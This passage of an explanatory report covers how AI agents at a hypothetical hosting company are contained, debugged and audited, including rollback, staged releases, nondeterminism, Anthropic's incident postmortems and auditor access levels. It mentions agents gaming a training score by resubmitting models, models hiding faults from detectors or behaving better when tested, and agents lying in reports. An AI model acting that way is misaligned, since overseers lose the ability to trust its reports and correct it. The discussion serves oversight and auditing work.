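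For most of the hosting company's work, nobody can list the steps beforehand. If it asks agents to make a shop's website faster, the second step depends on what the first one finds. Two good plans may have almost no lines in common, so counting exact matches would find no majority. Voting also makes the agents follow instructions more faithfully, even when the instructions are wrong. If the playbook tells them to cut unused connections and has no exception for sales, all of them will vote to lower the limit to 200.

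Meyerson and colleagues claim to have solved only the problem of carrying out a plan, not that of finding one. They tested a version in which agents also vote on how to divide the problem. It multiplied five-digit numbers without error and reached about 95% accuracy on six-digit ones. This is encouraging, but multiplication has one right answer, and the general method remains unproven for work where people disagree about what a good answer is.

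### Containing a wrong action

Voting takes place before an action, and some wrong actions will still get through, so the design also has to make each action easy to undo and limit the damage it can do. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) gives the fullest recent description of such mechanisms. Malik, who works in networking for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, describes a system that handles network faults at a major cloud provider. One agent receives the alarm, another plans a remedy, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result.

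Suppose an agent at the hosting company plans to lower connection limits for 1,000 shops to save memory. Before it starts, the software makes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the current settings. Malik's system makes a checkpoint before changing any device, and also saves the agents' progress at important decisions so that they can resume after a crash.

The next safeguard limits how much a single action can affect, which engineers call its blast radius. In Malik's system, software works out which customers would suffer if the action failed, whether backup equipment could carry the load, and whether other work in progress would make things worse. It blocks any action above a set threshold and passes it to a person. It also caps how often agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once. At the hosting company, such a check would block a simultaneous change to 1,000 shops, whatever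 reasons the agent gave.

The agent could then use a staged release, which applies a change to a few shops, waits, and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. The early stages need to include enough shops to reveal a fault. If the lower limit breaks the checkout in 2% of shops, a first stage of five shops has a 10% chance of including one of them. With 50 shops the chance is 64%, and it takes about 150 to reach 95%. The waits also need to be long enough for a fault to appear. In the earlier example, the limit of 200 did no harm from Monday until the Friday sale, so a release that waited an hour between stages would have reached every shop before the fault was detected.

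If a check fails, the software rolls back the change. Malik's checking agent monitors the device for a set period after each repair and automatically restores the saved configuration if the device's health gets worse. Rollback works best soon after the change. By Friday, the hosting company's agents have made 4,000 further changes, and going back to Sunday's settings would undo those too. The company can restore only the one limit if it saved each change separately, though later changes may depend on that limit. A rollback also doesn't recover the orders that the shop lost in the meantime.

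A circuit breaker stops the automation when too many actions fail within a given time. One would have been useful in the AWS outage of October 2025, when the automation kept taking healthy machines out of service. It might have stopped the automation after a tenth of the machines had been removed. The right threshold isn't obvious, because in a real disaster more than a tenth may need to be removed.

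Some actions can't be undone, so a careful design puts reversible actions before irreversible ones. An agent that wants to remove an unused database can block access to it for 30 days and delete it only if nobody complains. The same approach would have suited the AWS clean-up program that deleted the address list in use. Malik has a stricter rule that every action must be reversible, but he also has a risk class for destructive actions, so the rule can't hold literally in every case. Destructive actions are the ones that most need a person's approval or a fixed safety check, ideally one that engineers have proved correct.

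### Authority that rises and falls with performance

These limits needn't be the same for every agent and every task. Malik's system has five levels of authority. At level 0 the agent only suggests an action, and a person carries it out. At level 1 it acts after a person approves, and at level 2 it acts alone and a person reviews the action afterwards. Level 3 removes the person for approved categories of incident. At level 4 the agent may also revise its own procedures. (The numbers don't match Google's, whose L2 is closest to level 1 here.)

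An agent moves up a level by meeting thresholds on several measures for a minimum period. The measures include how often it resolves incidents correctly, how long it takes, how often it acts unnecessarily, how often its work triggers a rollback, and how often people overrule it. Demotion is automatic and doesn't wait for the period to end. If failures in one category exceed a threshold, the agent loses authority for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to only giving advice.

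Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood failures without a person and has cut resolution time from hours to minutes. It acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and he reports that none of these actions affected customers. No action reached further than predicted, and there were no critical incidents.

Those are good results, but they come from one engineer at the company, who doesn't give the number of incidents, the thresholds or the length of the trial. "Zero critical incidents" is much weaker evidence after 200 repairs than after 200,000. The 90% figure applies to categories that people had already judged suitable, and he says novel failures still need human experts. The figure doesn't contradict the much lower repair rates that Clark, Fu and their colleagues found on harder and less familiar problems.

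As with restarts, a short clean record is weak evidence. Showing that an agent's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases in a row without a failure (at 95% confidence). That takes three days for a routine setting that the hosting company's agents change 100 times a day. For a fault that occurs twice a month, it takes more than 12 years, and by then the company will have replaced the model many times. Each replacement arguably resets the record, since the successes belonged to a different model. On this basis, agents can earn authority over common, minor tasks fairly quickly, but probably never over rare emergencies.

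### Counting the corrections

A good correction mechanism can keep a fault hidden while it grows. Suppose the hosting company's agents make 10 bad changes in the first week and the number doubles every week, perhaps because one agent's flawed notes are spreading to the others. Automatic rollback catches 99% of the bad changes. Over five weeks the agents make 310 of them, but customers see only about three failures, which look like ordinary bad luck.

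Suppose the rollback software can handle 200 changes a week. In the sixth week there are 320 bad changes, and more than 120 get through. To customers, the service seems to collapse overnight, but the number of rollbacks had been doubling for over a month. Anyone counting them would have seen the trend by the third or fourth week.

Voting hides faults in a similar way. If one of three models starts giving wrong answers every time, the other two outvote it and the service keeps running. But the service is no longer protected against further errors, since a mistake by either of the other two would leave no correct majority. Counting how often each model loses the vote would reveal the fault within a day. In MAKER, the final list of moves was perfect, so it didn't show the trouble at step 10,241. Meyerson and colleagues know about it only because they recorded the number of votes at each step.

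The software needs to record every correction: each outvoted or discarded answer, retry, restart, rollback and circuit-breaker trip. It also has to record how many actions the agents took, because 50 rollbacks in 1,000 changes is ten times the rate of 50 in 10,000. An alarm on the correction rate can warn engineers while customers are still getting correct service.

A low rollback count is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the agents make few mistakes or that the checks miss them. This weakens Malik's use of rollbacks to decide promotions, because a lax checking agent also produces few rollbacks. His other measures, such as how often people overrule the agents, offset this only while people are still reviewing the agents' work. The hosting company could test the checks by planting a few harmless wrong changes each week and counting how many trigger a rollback. If the checks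 catch only six out of ten, there are probably many more bad changes than the record shows. The agents shouldn't be able to tell which changes are planted or edit the count.

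## How is a fault traced, and how is the repair checked?

When rollbacks increase, the hosting company knows that something is wrong but not what. An engineer or an agent then works through a procedure much older than AI: define the failure, reproduce it, find the layer it comes from, search the recent changes to that layer, confirm the cause by removing it and putting it back, repair the fault, and test whether the repair has broken anything else. AI models complicate most of these steps, mainly because the same input doesn't always give the same output.

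### From a complaint to a layer

Suppose a shop's customers complain that its checkout "sometimes doesn't work". That is too vague for an engineer to test. A testable version would be that about 0.8% of checkout requests since Tuesday have taken more than 30 seconds, compared with almost none the week before. The engineer can then count slow requests before and after a repair.

Failures by agents are harder to define. An agent's bad decision can go unnoticed, like the silent error on AWS's support site, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the consequences may appear only many steps later. For example, an agent that misreads a customer's contract at step 3 might close the wrong account at step 40 without producing an error message. The definition therefore has to describe the wrong result, because there may be no crash to look for.

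Next, the engineer tries to reproduce the failure on a test copy of the system. If the copy doesn't fail, any difference between it and the live system could be the cause. Here it might be the load, since the copy has no customers.

To find the faulty layer, the engineer changes one layer at a time and keeps the others the same. If the timeouts continue with every agent switched off, no agent is causing them at that moment, though one may have left a bad setting behind. If an agent keeps choosing bad settings, the engineer can run it with last month's playbook, then with the previous model, then with a different monitoring tool. The change that stops the failure suggests where the fault is, but it can mislead, because a better model may choose good settings despite a faulty playbook.

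### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A language model computes a score for every token that could come next. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. This step is called sampling, and it means that two runs on the same input can differ by design. Engineers can switch this randomness off by setting the temperature, a control in the software, to zero, so that the software always picks the token with the highest score.

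Outputs still vary at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

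The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s together first, it then adds 8 to 1,230, gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. That order depends on the size of the batch, which is the group of requests the chip is processing together. So other customers' requests slightly change the arithmetic behind each answer.

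These differences matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, two candidate tokens swapped rank, and the rest of the text changed. It also reports that a change in the batch altered which function the model called, or how it called it, in 2 of 188 test queries. If that rate held for the hosting company, and each configuration change took one call, about ten changes a day would depend on what other customers were doing.

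Engineers can prevent this by making the chip add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines did so, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *CoRun* (2026) reports a larger slowdown, from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Its own method, which pads batches to a fixed shape, reduces the time to 32.6 milliseconds. Qi and colleagues fix the shapes that the chip processes, and report that one version of their method adds less than 1% to the delay of ordinary batching. For debugging, the company could accept even the slowest of these methods, because it needs exact repetition only on the test copy.

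"Deterministic" settings don't always produce identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested such settings in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models. With one small Llama model, three of the four configurations matched exactly in every test. With a small Gemma model, all four produced mismatches in every category of test, including when the software split a prompt into pieces or reused earlier work. The engine that Qin and colleagues built passed all 5,488 comparisons. A deterministic model can still be wrong, however, since it can make the same mistake every time.

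### Replaying an agent's run

The hosting company rents its model, so it can't choose how the developer's chips add numbers, but it can record the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends recording every unpredictable input, including the model's outputs, so that the ordinary code around the model can run again exactly as before. The paper also recommends reporting how often the replayed actions match the originals, instead of promising that they will.

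*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of controlled replay from a live rerun. In a live rerun the agent calls its tools again, so a different result may mean that the agent behaved differently or that the world had changed. A controlled replay freezes the environment, so a change in the world can't explain the difference. Saved tool responses aren't enough for this, because the agent may make a call that it didn't make the first time, and the replay software needs a rule for handling it.

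A replay can differ from the original run even when the agent's actions are identical. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment made of simulated apps. They counted a replay as faithful if its printed output, database changes and final verdict all matched the original. With the declared settings, 42 replays were faithful. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 were. Most of this 26-case gap came from the expiry times of login tokens in the printed text, and comparing only the databases and verdicts reduced it to four. In those four cases, the databases differed even though the output and verdict matched, so an engineer who checked only the verdict would have missed the difference.

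Recordings can contain passwords and personal data. *Chronicle* (2026) removes sensitive values before saving anything, which is safer but could remove the value that caused the failure.

### Searching 1,024 changes

Suppose the engineer has traced the timeouts to the shop's settings, and the agents made 1,024 changes between the last good day and the first bad one. Checking them one at a time could take 1,024 tests. Instead, the engineer builds a copy with only the first 512 changes and tries the checkout. If the checkout fails, the fault is among those 512, and if it works, the fault came later. Repeating this on the remaining changes halves the number of suspects each time, so ten tests leave one (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

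This only works if every test gives a reliable answer, and an intermittent fault often stays hidden. If a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance that n requests in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To see at least one failure with 95% probability, the engineer needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, that is 373 requests. For one that affects 16%, it is only 18.

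Each test in a series of ten has to be more reliable than a single test would. If the engineer misses the fault once, the search continues in the wrong half of the list and ends at the wrong change. In the worst case, where all ten copies contain the fault, tests that each catch it 95% of the time lead to the right change only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole search to succeed 95% of the time, each test has to catch the fault about 99.5% of the time. That takes 657 requests per test (6,570 in total) for the 0.8% fault and 31 per test (310 in total) for the 16% fault.

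It therefore helps to make the fault more frequent before starting the search. If the cause is a low connection limit, sending the test copy as much traffic as a busy sale brings might raise the failure rate from 0.8% to 16%, and the search would then need over 6,000 fewer requests.

Testing takes more requests if some fail for other reasons. Suppose 1% of checkouts time out because of slow phones and bad connections. A single timeout then doesn't prove the fault is present, and the engineer has to distinguish a rate of 1.8% from one of 1%. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, that takes roughly 4,700 requests to each of the two versions.

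Halving also finds the change after which the failure first appeared, which may not be the whole fault. If an old setting and a new one cause trouble only together, the search will find just the new one. If the list contains two separate faults, the search will find the earlier one, and customers will still see timeouts after the engineer repairs it.

### Did the repair work, or did the rerun get lucky?

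Suppose the search ends at the change that lowered the connection limit from 500 to 200. On the test copy, the engineer raises the limit to 500 and the timeouts stop. They may have stopped for another reason, such as a backup job finishing at the same moment, so the engineer lowers the limit to 200 again. If the timeouts return, and stop again when the limit goes back up, a coincidence is unlikely. Each of these checks needs as many requests as a test in the search.

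An agent's mistake is harder to confirm this way, because a second run may go differently whatever the engineer changes. For *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures by three systems of cooperating agents. Plain reruns reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time, even at temperature zero. Yet the three methods that restarted the whole task, with or without feedback on the failed answer, each repaired at most 6.9% of the failures in three attempts. Most of the reruns that escaped the original failure must therefore have failed differently. An engineer who checked only for the old symptom would have counted those as repairs.

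Luan and colleagues' method replays the recorded run up to a chosen step, feeding the agents their old inputs and outputs, and then lets them continue live. This raised the reproduction rate to 81%. Using the method to change one suspicious step repaired 20% of the failures in a single attempt.

A fairer test also measures how often the agent would have recovered without help. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore the environment to the moment before a suspected mistake, replace one action, and let the agent continue five times. They then repeat the process with the agent's original action as a placebo. If four of the five corrected runs succeed and only one of the five placebo runs does, they credit the repair with 60 percentage points instead of 80.

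The best of 13 AI models scored 51.3 points across 62 failures, and there were five failures that no model could repair. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. A high score doesn't prove that a model found the root cause, because a correction made well after the original mistake can still work. Skill at explaining a failure afterwards also doesn't guarantee skill at preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing completed runs but the weakest of five models at stepping in during a run.

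Researchers can also confirm a cause by putting an error into a successful run and checking whether the run then fails. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of test cases built this way that includes only runs that failed after the error was added. The hosting company could build its own practice cases the same way, and would know the cause of each one for certain.

### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

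Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail faults in the software and hardware that run a large AI model. Users began to complain in early August 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse. The complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent. It found three faults that overlapped in time.

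| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | New routing logic from September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback on September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks from September 4, then a change of method |

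The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which misrouted many more of them. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request was misrouted would probably have the next one misrouted too, while other users saw nothing wrong. Anthropic therefore received reports that seemed to contradict each other.

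The compiler bug had a longer history. (A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip.) In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software on Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and it added a workaround. Engineers later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. In late August they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

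Halving the list of changes would have pointed to the August repair, which was correct within its scope, but the deeper bug was older. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. A setup that fixes the batch size to make runs repeatable could have hidden it completely. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the change there as a precaution. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

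Anthropic tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to small groups first, but these checks missed all three faults. It says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer still passes, and partly because the company relied too much on noisy evaluations. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions, a fault that hits 0.8% of requests affects about four of them. Even if it ruins all four answers, the score falls by less than one point, and chance alone can easily move it by two. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

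Anthropic said it would develop tests that better distinguish working software from broken software and run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Seven months later, users were complaining about Claude's performance again, and by April 14, 2026, Nolan (2026) was covering the complaints for Fortune in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three separate changes, only two of which overlapped in time. This time the faults were in the product built around the model, and the company's API worked normally.

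The first change, on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits had made the program appear frozen. Anthropic made this trade-off deliberately, and the software worked as intended. Users disliked the result, so on April 7 Anthropic called the decision wrong and reversed it. The word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault fits this case because Anthropic judged the change to be wrong only after users had tried it.

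On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion continued on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, it ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This test covered only one bug, whose location the engineers already knew, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the newer model would raise.

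The last change, on April 16, added a line to Claude Code's instructions that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. In one test, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

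In both years users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. In 2025 Anthropic promised new tests for the live service, but these would at best partly protect against bad instructions or lost reasoning. After the second incident it promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model, have more staff use the same version as customers, and release risky changes gradually. These promises seem sensible, but Anthropic wrote both accounts itself and didn't say in either how small a drop in quality the new tests can detect.

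### When the fault is in the trained model

None of these six faults was in the model's weights. If training has left a model with a tendency to treat spare capacity as waste, an engineer can't remove that tendency by deleting a line of code. The possible repairs are to go back to an earlier model, change the instructions, train the model further, or edit the weights directly.

Rolling back to the earlier model is the quickest repair if that model doesn't have the fault, but it loses everything the newer model does better. The company also has to check the instructions, because it may have written them for the newer model. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code for each model before release, and the length limits it introduced alongside Opus 4.7 also made Opus 4.6 worse. Anthropic now tries to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for.

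Instructions are quick to add and easy to withdraw. The hosting company, for example, could tell its agents never to lower a connection limit before a sale. But one harmless-looking line can damage work unrelated to its purpose, as the length limits did. The underlying tendency also remains in the weights and may show up in a situation the instruction doesn't mention.

Further training can change the tendency itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can find training methods that do this. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes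 at a time, and received scores from a separate program.

On each test, training was scored by the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. This matters because improvements from training on only one test didn't carry over to others.

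For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which 28 human researchers had proposed ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one. That comparison favours the agents, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

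Chen and colleagues' evidence on side effects is weaker. They rejected any method whose 95% confidence interval for performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions fell entirely below the original model's. With a score near 80% on a 500-question test, that interval extends about 3.5 points each way, so a three-point drop could pass. Anthropic withdrew its length limits because of a 3% drop. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have harmed abilities they didn't measure, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

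Repairing one fault can also worsen another. Chen and colleagues cite work in which training a model to behave more consistently strengthened its existing bad tendencies. When they moved on to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore had an agent work on all ten faults together, and rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse. They also rejected attempts that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise more often that it was being tested. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. That is a good result for 2,400 training examples, but it covers only faults that somebody already knew how to measure. Training against a detector can also teach a model to hide a fault from the detector without fixing it.

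Direct editing changes selected weights without a full round of training. Some of the agents' methods against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) combined further training with an edit to the part of the model's internal activity linked to refusing requests. Because the agents used the two together, the results don't show what editing does alone. An edit needs the same tests for side effects as retraining, even if it looks more precise, because the same weights take part in many tasks.

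The hosting company can't retrain or edit a model that it rents. It can report the fault to the developer, change the model's instructions in the meantime, and add a fixed rule that blocks any connection limit below the shop's past peak. When the developer sends a corrected model, the company can test it on saved copies of past failures and on a sample of ordinary jobs that the old model did well, since the developer's tests are unlikely to include either.

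## What must an auditor be allowed to see?

The hosting company can test a corrected model on the failures it has saved, but an outsider, such as the insurer of the shop whose checkout failed, sees only what the company hands over. How much the insurer needs to see depends on what it wants to know. Suppose it asks whether the agents lower connection limits more often for small shops than for large ones, whether the answers the company passes on really came from the model, and whether the agents tell engineers the truth in their reports. A long list of past decisions could answer the first question, but it wouldn't show whether the company had falsified an answer or an agent had lied.

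### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gave the first full account of what an auditor can establish with different kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. This can prove that a fault exists. For example, an auditor who tells an agent about Friday's sale and sees it lower the connection limit anyway has found a fault without examining the model's internals. But black-box access can't prove that there are no faults, because the auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual.

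Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that safeguards on a public model can hide what it can do, and that limits on the number of requests can leave the auditor with too few answers for a statistically sound result. A developer can solve both problems without revealing anything internal by giving the auditor a higher request limit and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

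Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Suppose the agent keeps the connection limit at 500 in a test. The probabilities might show that it came close to writing 200, which a black-box auditor could learn only by repeating the test many times.

With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. The auditor can also calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, or train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. White-box access doesn't make the weights readable, but it allows much more demanding tests.

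Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff. It lets an auditor answer questions that can't be answered by examining the model. To check the promise that engineers approve every database change, the insurer's auditor needs to see approval records and talk to engineers, and the weights would be useless. Documents also help an auditor who has the weights, because they show which faults the developer has already looked for and how. An auditor may even want to test how well the staff understand the system they are responsible for.

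### Access levels and assurance levels

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they think correspond to three phrases in the code. (These have nothing to do with Epoch AI's AL0 to AL5, which measure how much of a research task AI does.)

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Where it might be suitable | Phrase in the code |
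|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation's results | "more innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a form of access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a longer assessment can take more than 20 working days. Auditors with only a few days may not have time to find the mistakes in their own tests, and those mistakes could lead them to miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

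*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second scale, which grades an audit's conclusions. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence a reader can have in the findings and how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier developers. AAL-2, which the paper recommends that leading companies reach soon, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an examination of the whole organisation. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would change the conclusions. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, so auditors can't currently guarantee that a frontier developer hasn't misled them.

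The same audit can get very different grades on the two scales. Suppose the AI developer gives an auditor a model's complete weights and extensive documentation, which is AL3. If the auditor can't check that the hosting company's agents run on those weights and not a later version, the assurance about the hosting company is still low. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover organisations because a company can pass every test of its models and still have poor security, or use a riskier model internally than the one it sells. They also say that findings should expire once their assumptions no longer hold, so an audit of the hosting company's agents might be valid only until the developer replaces the model.

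*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would have more work if companies followed the paper's advice. This is a reason to look for evidence on how much difference deeper access makes.

### What each kind of access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), using three audit tasks that resemble the insurer's three questions. For each task, they trained a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor, to reach the right verdict from the information it was given. They varied the depth of the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it could make, and its size, which was their measure of the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

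In the fairness task, a probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, pushing some towards a large gap and others towards a small one. The probe was given between 4 and 100 answers. For the larger probes, more answers reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of answers. Access to the model's hidden layers, between its input and its output, reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

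This result makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor can measure it from the outputs alone. If an auditor simply compares two rates near 50%, the typical error is about 50 percentage points with two answers from each group and about 10 with 50 answers from each. The hosting company's agents make 10,000 changes in ten days. If half of those changes concern small shops, the insurer could measure the difference to within about one percentage point without seeing any part of the model.

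The second task was to detect a developer who answers dishonestly. When the auditor asks about one input, the developer returns the model's answer to a different one. At the hosting company, the auditor might describe a shop with a sale on Friday and receive the agent's answer for a similar shop with no sale. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to spot by choosing the closest input for which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence.

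The score used for this task, AUROC, is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A probe that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the two correctly scores 1.

When the probe saw only the final answers, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. To do better, it would have had to learn the audited model itself. Adding the raw number behind each answer raised the average score by 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The resulting average of roughly 0.69 is still far from reliable. With this extra information, more queries helped only up to about 100 per model. Goyal and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could fake the activations too, but that faking several layers consistently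 is harder than changing one answer.

The third task was to tell when a language model was lying. The audited models were four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) told the model either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

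| What the probe could see | Score with 100 transcripts | Score with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 30 times as many transcripts and no hidden layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035. The benefit also varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where deeper layers kept helping. A regulator who set an access rule after testing Gemma might underestimate what an auditor of Mistral needs.

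Even a probe with a high score can raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose the hosting company's agents write 1,000 reports a day and ten contain lies. A probe with a score of about 0.96 might catch nine of them while also flagging 99 of the 990 honest ones. An engineer would then have to check 108 reports to find the nine that contain lies.

The probes had a bigger problem with kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on these, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the data. In one new kind, models denied knowing an answer because the user had said they wanted to do harm. In another, models under such pressure changed the answer they normally gave. On the changed answers, the probes did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Adding training data beyond about 560 transcripts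 often lowered scores on the new kinds of lie, as did access to the hidden layers on the changed answers. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may partly have learned to detect the order to lie. An agent at the hosting company that hides a failed job has had no such order, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to the score the insurer would get.

All these figures come with caveats. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and the trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs, but a real auditor may get only one. On the other hand, a cleverer method might do better with the same access. The experiment also didn't test access to weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to both found a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries didn't.

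Still, auditors and companies can use the results to negotiate access. A company that refuses to release its weights might agree to supply one layer's activations, which Charnock and colleagues would count as grey-box access. An auditor checking for unfair treatment could accept black-box access in exchange for many more queries.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who needs to examine documents, conversations and a model that changes every few weeks can hardly work from outside the company. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its internal systems. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised these evaluators "employee-like access".

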